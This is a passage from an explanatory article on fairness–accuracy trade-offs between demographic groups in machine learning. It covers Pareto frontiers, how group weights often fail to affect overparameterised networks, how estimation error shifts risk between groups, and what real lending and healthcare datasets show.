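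This works on a frontier of any shape. For any Pareto-optimal model away from the ends of the frontier, we can choose λ so that the model's two terms are equal. A model with a smaller maximum would have to make both terms smaller, which means a lower risk for both groups. No such model exists, because the original model is Pareto-optimal.

The method can still return a dominated model when models tie. A fourth model with risks of (3.2, 2) would dominate C, but both would score 1.1 at λ = 0.5. Wei and Niethammer acknowledge that some solutions are only weakly Pareto-optimal for this reason. The designer can avoid such solutions by choosing the tied model with the lowest total risk.

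The designer also needs to know R_r* and R_b*, and so has to find each group's best model first. Wei and Niethammer used prediction error and unfairness as their two objectives, and rescaled both using the range of values seen while training the models at the two ends of the frontier. They say the method takes no more computing than a weighted sum, which seems right, since those two models belong on the grid anyway. But a poor estimate of either end will shift all the points in between.

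A bigger drawback is that the Chebyshev version changes the meaning of λ. There, λ/(1 − λ) sets the ratio of the two groups' shortfalls instead of an exchange rate between their errors, so the aim at λ = 0.5 is a model that leaves both groups equally far from their own best. A weight chosen for one method should therefore not be carried over to the other.

### Kinks and flat stretches

Corners and straight stretches are easiest to see with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender approves or refuses applicants, and a group's risk is its share of wrong decisions. Applicants have one of three kinds of credit file: short, mixed or long. For short and mixed files the best decision differs between the two groups, and for long files it is the same. The lender starts from the red group's best rule and switches decisions one kind of file at a time:

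| λ | Decisions switched | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | none | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 to 0.8 | short files | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| below 2/3 | short and mixed files | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| no weight | short and mixed files, and 10% of long files | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

Each of the first three rules is a kink, or corner, in the frontier. Designers choosing between a λ of 0.1 and 0.6 would get the same rule here, but moving λ from 0.66 to 0.67 changes the rule and shifts the blue group's error rate by ten percentage points.

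The frontier is a straight line between two kinks. At exactly λ = 2/3, switching the mixed files adds 0.05 to the red group's risk and subtracts 0.10 from the blue group's, which leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Switching any random share of them also leaves it unchanged, so a finer grid of weights cannot find the points between the kinks, and the designer has to choose the share directly.

Liang and colleagues show that the frontier for yes-or-no decisions always has this form when the inputs take a limited number of values and any rule is allowed. Decisions switch in order of how much the blue group gains for each unit of extra red risk, with the largest gains first. Once every disagreement is settled in the blue group's favour, the model has the lowest possible risk for that group. If the inputs are red-skewed, the frontier continues with switches that raise both groups' risks, starting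 with those that raise the red group's risk most relative to the blue group's. In the table, the last step towards equality is to make the wrong decision for one in ten applicants with long files.

### When any decision rule is allowed

With only three kinds of file, the lender needs a lottery to stop partway through a group of applicants. If the estimated chance of repayment varies smoothly from person to person, the lender can move a cut-off slightly instead. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove more generally that when a decision-maker weighs its own utility against a fairness score, every Pareto-optimal rule uses a fixed cut-off on the probability of success for each group. They allow any rule, including rules that differ between groups, and a wide range of fairness scores based on how decisions affect each group on average.

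The proof starts from a rule that has no single cut-off for some group. The decision-maker can then accept slightly more people from that group at one probability and slightly fewer at another, in proportions that leave the group's score unchanged. At least one such swap raises the decision-maker's utility, so the original rule was not Pareto-optimal.

Some of these cut-offs are reversed, accepting people below a certain probability and refusing those above it. Suppose the score compares how often accepted applicants in each group repay. If one group's accepted applicants repay more often, the lender can lower that group's repayment rate by accepting riskier members in place of safer ones. This is another case of levelling down, which a search limited to ordinary cut-offs would miss.

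Wilms and Heitz trace the frontier without weights by trying every combination of cut-offs on a grid and discarding the dominated ones. In a synthetic example with two groups, a thousand cut-offs per group in each direction gave four million rules. A search like this works whether or not the frontier is convex, but the number of combinations would grow quickly with more groups.

Weights may reach more of the frontier than Wei and Niethammer feared if the classifier can take any form. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç et al., 2026) studies classifiers that can use group membership, in populations where the probability of a positive outcome varies continuously. It measures unfairness by the difference between the groups' approval rates, or by the same difference among people with positive outcomes. Under these conditions, every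 classifier on the frontier minimises error plus λ times the signed difference, for some λ.

They also show that, for approval rates, the size of λ never needs to exceed the larger group's share of the population. At that value the rule already approves everybody in one group and nobody in the other, so a larger λ would change nothing.

These results suggest that non-convex gaps come mostly from limits on the available models, such as a short list of products or a small network. Richer models or lotteries can remove the gaps. Skew is harder to remove, because a more flexible model does not reduce noise that cannot be predicted from the inputs.

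Chai and colleagues avoid the limits of any particular training method by directly optimising four numbers, the shares of actual positives and actual negatives that the classifier gets right in each group. Accuracy is a weighted sum of the four, which makes the problem convex and quick to solve. The result is an upper limit on performance for a given type of network, and it may include points that no trainable network can reach.

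### Three or more groups

The convexity result holds for any number of groups, and Chebyshev scalarisation uses one term per group. Balance is harder to extend beyond two groups, because every pair of groups can be balanced even when the whole set is not.

Suppose three groups have equal noise and their best coefficients are 0, 1 and 2, with risks of β² + 1, (β − 1)² + 1 and (β − 2)² + 1. Any two of these groups would be balanced without the third. At β = 1 the risks are 2, 1 and 2. The middle group has the lowest risk because the compromise between the other two is also its own best coefficient. Moving β in either direction widens the gap between the highest and lowest risk.

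If we add a useless input that is zero for everyone outside the middle group, a large enough coefficient on it raises that group's risk to 2 and closes the gap without benefiting anyone else. No set of positive weights would select that model, but a penalty on the gap between the highest and lowest risk can. Subtracting the penalty from the best-off group's weight gives that group's net weight, which turns negative if the penalty is large enough. The threshold tends to be lower when more groups share the total weight: it is 0.5 with two equally weighted groups and 0.125 with eight.

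## Does the trained model carry out the weight that was chosen?

A linear regression trained on plenty of data comes very close to the ideal model for its λ. But a large neural network can make nearly the same predictions whatever λ its designer sets, and a model fitted to a small sample can end up on a different part of the frontier from the one the designer aimed at. In some problems λ makes no difference, because one model is best for both groups.

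### One best model at every weight

In the formula for the best unrestricted model, λ has no effect at inputs where both groups have the same chance of the outcome, or at inputs that occur in only one group. Martinez and colleagues point out that if either condition holds at every input, the Pareto frontier shrinks to a single point. If the inputs almost perfectly determine group membership, the frontier is almost a point.

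With a restricted model, the groups can conflict even when inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in both. Suppose outcomes equal X² plus noise for everybody, and X is 1 for every red borrower and 2 for every blue borrower. A lender who predicts with βX does best with β = 1 for the red group and β = 2 for the blue group. These coefficients and the group risks are the same as in the earlier one-coefficient example, but here the whole conflict comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. If the lender replaces X with X², the same coefficient is best for both groups, so the choice of λ no longer affects it. It therefore makes sense to try a richer model before arguing about the weight.

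### Predictions and cut-offs

A designer who cares more about one group can change the decisions even when λ cannot change the predictions. Suppose a lender has 100 loans to give and two groups of 200 applicants, with chances of repayment spread evenly from 0 to 100% in each group. The lender knows each applicant's chance and group. If repaid loans count equally in both groups, the best rule is to lend to everyone whose chance of repayment is above 75%, which gives 50 loans to each group.

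Now suppose the lender values a repaid loan to a red applicant 1.5 times as much as one to a blue applicant. The last red applicant accepted should then have a chance of repayment two-thirds as high as the last blue one. The cut-offs become 60% for red applicants and 90% for blue, and the red group gets 80 of the 100 loans. The predictions stay the same, and distorting them would only make the lender worse at picking the applicants who repay. Ashesh Rambachan, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Jens Ludwig argued in 2020 that, in general, a preference between groups should change the cut-offs but not the predictions.

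λ is a different kind of weight, because it multiplies prediction errors and not the benefits of a loan. At a credit score of 650, a higher λ raises the predicted chance of delinquency. That is more accurate for Black borrowers, but with a fixed cut-off it could cost them loans.

### Networks that fit every training example

If a network predicts every training outcome exactly, every example has a squared loss of zero, so the weighted sum is at its minimum, zero, for every λ. A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly in many ways, which give different predictions for new people, and changing λ does not favour one fit over another.

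Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained a network on 5,000 photographs of each, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship left. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, while 78% of networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed. (The comparison flatters the weighted models somewhat, since each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine networks, which averages out some of the randomness.)

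These weights applied to classes of image rather than groups of people, but the argument about perfect fits covers any weights on individual examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied groups in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs, which they divided into four groups by hair colour and gender. Blond men were the smallest group, and the weights gave all four groups equal influence.

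The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of their worst group in testing, even though their average test error was lower. On a second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted the training data perfectly.

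Sagawa and colleagues think that the large networks relied on gender, which predicts hair colour well in most of the photographs, and memorised the exceptions. Their simulations support this, since larger models no longer harmed the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when the misleading input carried no information.

### Why the weights drop out

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explain why the weights can fail to affect a linear model with more parameters than training examples. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Under squared loss, each small step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, exactly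 one total change of this kind fits every example. Training that reaches zero error therefore ends at the same model, whatever the weights.

They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. The result also covers methods that shift weight towards the group with the highest loss during training, provided the weights converge and every example keeps some weight. In a small demonstration with five images of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, unweighted training, fixed weights and shifting weights all produced the same parameters.

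Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the parameters of a classifier that separates its training data keep growing. In a linear classifier, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin to the nearest training examples. Reweighting the examples doesn't change that final boundary, although moving them can. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved this for fixed weights in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Zhai and colleagues extended the result to changing weights.

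One remedy is a penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularisation. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But the outcome then depends on both λ and the strength of the penalty, and they knew of no principled way to set the two together. Zhai and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, the model stays close to the unweighted one unless the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

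Discarding data can work better than weighting it. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, and trained a large network on those without weighting the groups. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best weighted model, and its average error was also slightly lower. Unlike weighting, removing examples changes what the network has to fit.

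### When weights still work in networks

All these results depend on long training and a near-perfect fit. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but people normally train BERT on such tasks for three or four. In the intensive-care study by Martinez and colleagues, weights raised a neural network's accuracy for the worst-off group from 19.0% to 72.6%.

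*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's experiments on artificial data and on the same collection of images. It again found that weighting had a strong effect early in training, but that the effect later faded.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, followed a small network as it learned four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network had separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare digits by step 150, but it did not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights, it had learned all these distinctions at a similar pace by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the weights change how quickly each distinction is learned but not the final state. For a network like this,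 λ does not define a trade-off by itself, because its effect also depends on when training stops and can be very small by step 700.

Weights also keep their effect when a designer freezes most of a large network and retrains only its last layer, a common way to correct a model. But they may have to be larger than expected. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, asked what weight on a rare class gives it the same error rate as a common one. With unlimited data the answer is the ratio of the class sizes, r. With limited data, under squared loss and for bell-shaped data with equal spread, it is

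r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ),

where π is the rare class's share of the data and δ is the number of parameters per training example. For a class that makes up 20% of the data, the formula gives these weights:

| Parameters per example | Weight needed on the rare class |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 or more | no weight is enough |

Stromberg and colleagues saw the same tendency in photographs of celebrities with and without straight hair. The best weight on the rarer class grew as they used fewer photographs for retraining.

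Most of this evidence comes from images, where a perfect fit to the training data often does no harm to average accuracy. Loan repayment is noisier, so a credit model that fits every past default has memorised a good deal of chance variation, which a lender should want to avoid anyway. The designer can still easily check whether the weight has an effect by training the model at λ = 0.1 and at λ = 0.9 and comparing each group's risk on held-out data. If the risks barely change between the two weights, one model may be best for both groups, or the network may have fitted its training data too closely for the weights to matter. Repeating the comparison with a smaller model or shorter training helps to tell these explanations apart.

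### Small errors that move risk between groups

A linear regression with more examples than inputs normally cannot fit its training data perfectly, so λ does affect the result. But the designer still has to estimate the coefficients from a sample. Fallah and colleagues show that an estimation error that barely changes the weighted sum can shift a good deal of risk from one group to the other.

In the one-coefficient example, λ = 2/3 gives an ideal β of 1.667 and a risk of 1.44 for both groups. If the fitted coefficient is slightly off, the risks change as follows:

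| Error in β | Change in red group's risk | Change in blue group's risk | Change in weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.143 | −0.227 | +0.0200 |
| +0.05 | +0.069 | −0.123 | +0.0050 |
| +0.01 | +0.013 | −0.026 | +0.0002 |
| −0.05 | −0.064 | +0.143 | +0.0050 |

An error of 0.05 raises the weighted sum by 0.005 but changes each group's risk by far more. Reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.01 shrinks the increase in the weighted sum a hundredfold, but shrinks the shift in risk between the groups only about tenfold.

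The reason is that, at β_λ, the exchange rate between the two groups' risks matches the weights, so small gains and losses cancel in the sum. For a fitted list of coefficients β̂, group g's risk changes by

(β̂ − β_λ)ᵀΣ_g(β̂ − β_λ) + 2(β̂ − β_λ)ᵀΣ_g(β_λ − β_g).

The first term depends on the square of the error and is never negative, while the second is proportional to the error and can have either sign. The two groups' second terms cancel when weighted by λ and 1 − λ, so only the squared terms remain in the weighted sum.

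Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the sample size. With a hundred times as much data, the excess in the weighted sum over its minimum falls to about a hundredth, but the typical shift in error between the groups falls only to about a tenth. A designer who checks only the weighted sum could conclude that the model is almost ideal while one group has noticeably more error than intended.

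Chance largely determines which group does better under the fitted model than under the ideal one. Fallah and colleagues prove that in large samples a given group has close to an even chance of doing better, provided that each group's inputs vary equally in every direction and the designer knows by how much. The groups cannot both do better, because the ideal model already minimizes the weighted sum of their risks.

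Averaged over many possible samples, both groups lose in that case, and the group with more widely spread inputs loses more. In the one-coefficient example, the blue group's average loss would be four times the red group's. This holds even if the sample contains far more blue borrowers, because both groups share any error in the coefficient. In simulations with 30 people from each group and blue inputs 2.5 times as spread out, the blue group's risk rose more than the red group's. With equal spreads and samples of 50 and 30, the two risks rose by about the same amount.

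### The effective weight

The designer can express such a shift as an effective weight, which is the λ whose ideal model has group risks closest to the fitted model's. In the table above, the designer chose λ = 0.67. An error of +0.05 in β lowers the effective weight to 0.61, and an error of −0.05 raises it to 0.71.

Fallah and colleagues calculated effective weights in simulations across the whole range of λ. The effective weight was larger than the chosen weight when the chosen weight was small, and smaller when it was large. Limited data therefore moved the models away from the ends of the frontier. Part of the reason is probably that a model meant to be best for the red group can't have an effective weight above 1, so any error in its weight must be downward.

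The pull was slightly stronger when the designer had to estimate how the inputs vary as well as how they relate to outcomes, because the ideal coefficients depend on both. Suppose a designer sets λ = 0.5 and knows that the best coefficient is 2 for the blue group and 1 for the other group. The average of X² is 4 for the blue group and 1 for the other, but the designer estimates the blue group's average as 3. The fitted coefficient will then be 1.75 instead of 1.80. This error grows with the gap between the two groups' best coefficients, and it is zero if they are equal. It is also zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where only one group's coefficient counts.

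A lender may be able to avoid this mistake because it usually has application files for many more people than it has repayment records for. Fallah and colleagues recommend fitting each group's coefficients separately on the repayment records, then combining them using what the application files show about how the inputs vary. This method has the smallest worst-case error when the inputs' variation is known exactly, and that error does not grow with the disagreement between the groups. Without that knowledge, and under their assumptions about the data, no method can improve on ordinary weighted least squares by more than a constant factor.

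### Dividing a sampling budget

If each repayment record costs the same to collect, how many should come from each group? When the designer knows how the inputs vary, Fallah and colleagues derive the rule

n_r/n_b = [λσ_r / ((1 − λ)σ_b)] × √[Tr(Σ_rΣ_λ⁻¹) / Tr(Σ_bΣ_λ⁻¹)].

Here σ_g is the standard deviation of the noise in group g's outcomes, Σ_λ is λΣ_r + (1 − λ)Σ_b, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The rule gives more of the sample to a group with a larger weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread inputs. It resembles Neyman allocation, a 1934 survey rule that samples more from large and varied parts of a population.

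In the one-coefficient example, the noise is equal and the square root is 1/2. A designer with λ = 0.5 should therefore take one red borrower for every two blue ones. At λ = 2/3 the designer should take equal numbers of each, and at λ = 0.8 two red borrowers for every blue one.

The rule minimises an upper bound on the expected cost rather than the cost itself, so its choice could be far from the best one in practice. In a simulation, the best red share of the sample was about 0.71, close to the 0.73 that the theory gave.

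When the designer also has to estimate how the inputs vary, the best split of the sample between the groups moves towards equal as the groups' coefficients grow further apart. In the simulations, the red group's best share moved from near λ to near one half. The extra error depends on 1/n_r + 1/n_b. For a fixed total sample size, this sum is smallest when the two samples are equal. So a designer who cares much more about one group may still need a large sample from the other, because the ideal compromise depends on both.

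### A group's weight and its share of the sample

Fallah and colleagues stress that λ sets how much a group's errors matter, while n_r/(n_r + n_b) reflects how much information the designer has about that group. A lender can collect extra data on a group without giving its errors more weight.

Ordinary training sets λ to the red group's share of the sample, whatever weight the lender chose. If the lender wants λ = 0.2 but collects the same number of records from each group to get better estimates, each red record must count a quarter as much as each blue one.

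This correction may do nothing for a large network that fits its training data perfectly. The earlier experiments suggest that what such a network learns depends on which examples it is trained on and hardly at all on their weights. If so, the composition of the sample affects the trade-off whether or not the designer wants it to.

### Choosing λ after seeing the curve

A designer may prefer to fit models at many weights, look at the resulting frontier and only then choose λ. A statistical guarantee for one weight fixed in advance may not hold for a weight chosen this way, because its model may have looked good by chance.

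Fallah and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every λ at once. With high probability, the distance between the fitted model's true group risks and the ideal ones is at most a constant times

√(d/n_r) + √(d/n_b),

where d is the number of inputs (leaving out terms that are smaller in large samples or that depend on the chosen level of confidence). The designer can therefore pick any point after seeing the whole curve and keep the same guarantee. Collecting four times as much data from both groups halves the bound. Collecting more from only one group eventually stops helping, because the other group's term remains.

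The constant depends on features of the population that the designer won't normally know, so the designer can't use the bound to work out how many borrowers are enough. The bound also applies to the models' true risks, while the designer's curve shows estimates from held-out data. If the smaller group has only a few dozen people there, its estimated risks may be too rough to tell neighbouring points on the curve apart.

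## What do frontiers estimated from real data show?

Changing the group weights moves the worst-off group's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points on some datasets, but moves every group's accuracy by less than one point on others. Much of the difference comes from how researchers define the groups and which model they start from.

### Intensive care, skin lesions and incomes

Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the 10,000 most frequent words in one hospital's clinical notes. They divided the patients into eight groups by age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or non-white) and whether the patient survived. The groups ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the patients. They compared three ways of training neural networks under the Brier score: ordinary training, equal weight for every group, and weights adjusted to minimize the worst-off group's risk. They made the same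 comparison on photographs of skin lesions, with the seven diagnoses as groups, and on income data, with four groups by gender and ethnicity.

| Task | Training | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| | equal weights | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| | adjusted weights | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Skin lesions | ordinary | 78.5% | 2.6% |
| | equal weights | 70.1% | 52.6% |
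| | adjusted weights | 64.7% | 56.9% |
| Income (logistic regression) | ordinary | 84.7% | 80.6% |
| | equal weights | 84.7% | 80.5% |
| | adjusted weights | 84.5% | 80.6% |

For some patients, the ordinary intensive-care model did worse than a prediction of fifty-fifty for everyone. That prediction scores 0.5 in the version of the Brier score that Martinez and colleagues used, where lower is better. The ordinary model scored 1.05 for its worst group and the adjusted one 0.35.

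But the intensive-care groups are defined partly by the outcome, whether the patient died. Martinez and colleagues included it because the ordinary model did badly on patients who went on to die. A model that predicts death for everybody is always right for the four groups who died and always wrong for the four who survived, and predicting survival for everybody does the reverse. Unless the notes predict death perfectly, these groups are certain to conflict, and by a large amount. The weights mostly determine how many false alarms the hospital accepts for each death it correctly predicts, and it would face that choice even if all its patients were of the same age and ethnicity.

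The figures are therefore of little use for judging conflict between old and young patients or between white and non-white patients. Average accuracy fell by 13 points between the first model and the third, so predictions must have become less accurate overall for at least one of the four demographic groups.

The same applies to the skin lesions. The ordinary model showed no significant disparity by age or race, so Martinez and colleagues used the diagnosis to define the groups instead. Only the income task uses purely demographic groups, and there the weights made almost no difference. (They also tried a small German credit dataset, but the accuracy for women varied by several points from one random split of the data to the next, which is too much to tell the methods apart.)

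The intensive-care data also give an example of levelling down. Martinez and colleagues applied a correction to the model with adjusted weights, meant to equalise accuracy across groups. The largest difference between groups fell from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4% and the worst group's accuracy did not improve.

### Two hospital datasets

In a May 2024 version of their article, Liang and colleagues estimated frontiers for two healthcare datasets, using the share of wrong predictions as the loss. The first dataset covers 48,784 patients at a hospital that used an algorithm to choose people for an intensive care-management programme. It became well known in 2019, when Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors used it to show that Black and White patients with the same risk score differed substantially in how ill they were. Liang and colleagues predicted whether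 a patient would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year, a number that put the patient in roughly the sickest 3%.

A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on Black patients was wrong for 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. Another trained on White patients was wrong for 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. Black patients have the higher error rate under both models, so the inputs are skewed towards White patients.

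Choosing between the two models hardly affects White patients. The larger conflict is between accuracy and equality. Any model with equal error rates must be wrong for at least 4.2% of White patients, since no model does better than that for Black patients. Only about 2% of White patients were high-risk, so many of the extra errors would have to come from flagging healthy White patients as high-risk. If the hospital enrolled everyone flagged, it would close the gap in error rates by giving White patients places in the programme that they didn't need.

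The low error rates also make the models look better than they are. Predicting that nobody is high-risk would be wrong for about 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients. The best model for Black patients removes about a third of the errors for that group, and the models remove very few of the errors for White patients. Much of the gap in error rates between the groups reflects the larger share of Black patients who are seriously ill.

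The second dataset has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task is to predict whether women and men, the two groups, will be readmitted to the hospital. The model that is best for women has error rates of 39.3% for women and 39.4% for men, and the model that is best for men has an error rate of 39.3% for both. The inputs are balanced, and the whole frontier is close to a single point. The error rates are still high, only about seven percentage points below the 46% that would result from predicting that no patient is readmitted.

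Liang and colleagues then asked what would change if the hospital could use a separate linear rule for each group. In both datasets, designers who cared only about total error or only about the gap gained almost nothing, while those who cared about both gained most. This complicates the debate over race in medical algorithms, where each side tends to argue from a single goal, total accuracy for supporters of using race and equality for opponents.

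### Testing whether a model can be improved

An estimated gap or frontier may be partly due to chance, so researchers have developed formal tests. Liu and Molinari test whether the inputs are balanced. They subtract the blue group's risk from the red group's, once under the red group's best model and once under the blue group's best model, and multiply the two differences. A positive product means the inputs are skewed, and a clearly negative product means they are balanced. For the care-management data, the differences are 2.3 and 3.1 percentage points, so the product is positive.

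For the diabetes data, the product is about zero, which this test cannot classify. Liang and colleagues instead tested whether the two groups' error rates were within one percentage point of each other under both best models. The evidence for this was very strong with linear models, but with random forests it was significant at the 10% level and not at 5%.

A regulator may care more about whether a particular model lies on the frontier than about the frontier's shape. Liu and Molinari test this by looking for an achievable pair of risks that FA-dominates the existing model's pair. They also estimate how far the model is from the fairest point on the frontier.

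*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach. The analyst splits the data in two, searches one part for a better model by any method, and checks on the other part whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. The analyst can also test for an improvement of a given size, for instance whether some model could cut the gap by a fifth without raising either group's error.

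A single split may give a favorable result by chance, and an analyst who wants a particular answer could keep splitting the data until it appears. Auerbach and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different splits and take the median p-value, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no improvement existed. They conclude at the 5% level that the model can be improved only if the median is below 2.5%. They prove that this test is harder to manipulate than one based on a single split.

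Their method estimates less than Liu and Molinari's, which recovers the whole frontier, but it handles more practical restrictions. For example, a hospital with a fixed number of places can limit the search to models that fill exactly that number. The method can also use one measure for accuracy and a different one for fairness. Failing to find a better model is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed one or the sample may have been too small to confirm it.

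Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital's original care-management algorithm. They found that the hospital could make the algorithm much fairer without losing accuracy, but they could not establish that the hospital could make it much more accurate without losing fairness. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Liu and Molinari also re-evaluated algorithms for hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate.

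### Several measures of fairness on one frontier

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, train models at different group weights and record how measures of unfairness other than the risk gap change along the Pareto frontier. Their software includes seven such measures. The user picks one, and the algorithm adjusts the group weights and the model together to find the Pareto-optimal model that does best on that measure.

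They compared this with ordinary training, equal group weights and the minimax rule, among other methods. Their method did better on the chosen measure and was no less accurate on test data. The improvement is expected, since the other methods fix the weights without using that measure. But it means that equal weights and the minimax rule are not reliable ways to improve a measure they were not designed for. Two designers who both want the "fairest" Pareto-optimal model may need different weights if they measure fairness differently.

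Tanji and colleagues also tested the common method of adding a fairness penalty to ordinary training. They used logistic regression on three samples of US employment data, with men and women as the groups and a penalty for treating similar individuals differently. As they raised the penalty, the models moved well away from the Pareto frontier. They call such models inefficient, which is right if only the two group risks matter. But a designer who also wants similar people to be treated alike might accept some loss to both groups to achieve that, just as a designer who dislikes gaps between the groups might when the inputs are skewed.

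They also warn that if the weights depend on people's outcomes as well as their group, the objective is no longer a weighted sum of the groups' risks, and the model may not be Pareto-optimal for those groups. This applies to the intensive-care study, where Martinez and colleagues' model was designed to be Pareto-optimal for eight groups defined partly by survival. Another model could still be better for all four demographic groups.

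### Why studies disagree about the trade-off

Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported in 2021 that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy were negligible in machine learning for public policy. Their finding and the intensive-care results can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

The choice of groups explains part of the difference. Groups defined by outcome almost always conflict, but women and men with diabetes hardly do. The starting model also matters, because ordinary training is meant to minimize average error, so any move towards the worst-off group should reduce average accuracy. In intensive care, average accuracy with the adjusted weights was 13 points lower than with ordinary training, but only 3 points lower than with equal weights.

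The starting model may also be some distance from the frontier. The hospital's care-management algorithm could become fairer without losing accuracy because better models existed. Once the hospital adopts one of the best models for Black patients, narrowing the gap further will raise errors for both groups because the data are skewed. A study of that hospital could therefore find no trade-off or a severe one, depending on whether it started from the algorithm in use or from the best one available.

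Even on the frontier, a trade-off can look negligible if one measures only overall accuracy. In the earlier one-coefficient example with equal noise, suppose the groups are equally large. The lowest average risk is 1.40, at β = 1.80. Moving to β = 1.75 has these effects:

| β | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk | Average risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 1.640 | 1.160 | 1.400 | 0.480 |
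| 1.75 | 1.563 | 1.250 | 1.406 | 0.313 |

The gap falls by about a third and the average risk rises by less than half a percent, but the blue group's risk rises by 8%. The two groups' changes nearly cancel in the average, as small estimation errors did in the weighted sum, so reporting only the gap and the average would suggest almost no trade-off. Studies that claim fairness barely reduces accuracy should therefore report each group's risk.

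### Biased labels

All these estimates compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that such outcomes are usually proxies for what the decision-maker cares about, and that a model can predict the proxy accurately but still be wrong about what it stands for. If the recorded outcome is biased against a group, a correction for fairness may lower measured accuracy while raising true accuracy.

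Cofone's main example is predicting reoffending. Courts observe only rearrests, and Cofone cites estimates that police are on average more than twice as likely to arrest Black suspects as White ones. Training on more arrest records doesn't help, because the model only gets better at predicting arrests.

Using rearrests to measure reoffending can badly distort a frontier. Suppose 30% of released people in each group reoffend, and police catch 60% of reoffenders in the red group and 30% in the blue group. The rearrest rates are then 18% and 9%. If a model has to make one prediction for everybody, the groups' interests appear to conflict, although predicting 30% would be best for both. The bias can also hide a conflict. With the same policing, if 20% of the red group and 40% of the blue group reoffend, both rearrest rates are 12%, and the frontier shrinks to a point even though the groups' true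 best predictions are far apart.

The care-management algorithm had a similar problem. It predicted patients' healthcare costs, and Obermeyer and co-authors found that less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. One remedy is to change the label, and Liang and colleagues did this by counting chronic illnesses instead of costs. They still found skewed inputs, so the better label did not remove the tension between accuracy and equality. (A count of recorded illnesses may itself miss people who rarely see a doctor.)

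Cofone is right that a measured trade-off does not prove a real one. But the word "myth" is too strong if it suggests that a perfect label would end the trade-off, because true outcomes can also relate to the inputs differently in the two groups. Cofone claims only that no *general* trade-off exists, and the draft proposes a test for when one may arise.

Cofone also relies on model multiplicity, the finding by Emily Black and others that many different models usually have about the same overall accuracy. A designer can therefore often find a less discriminatory model with little loss of accuracy. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't remove the conflict between groups. If two groups are equally large and two models have the same average error, switching models can lower one group's error only by raising the other's by the same amount.

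Cofone also argues that many definitions of fairness already include accuracy, such as those that require equal error rates. But error rates can be equal and still high, and a designer can equalize them by raising the lower ones. Martinez and colleagues avoid the problem of biased labels by assuming that theirs are free of discrimination. That assumption is easier to accept for deaths in intensive care than for arrests.

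### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even an unbiased label may be missing for some people. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a lender refuses 40% of red applicants and 20% of blue applicants, and 10% of the borrowers in each group default. The lender wrongly approved these defaulters, who make up 6% of red applicants and 8% of blue applicants. It also wrongly refused anyone who would have repaid, but it doesn't know how many would have. Its total error rate is therefore between 6% and 46% for the red group and between 8% and 28% for the blue group, so it can't tell which group has the higher error rate.

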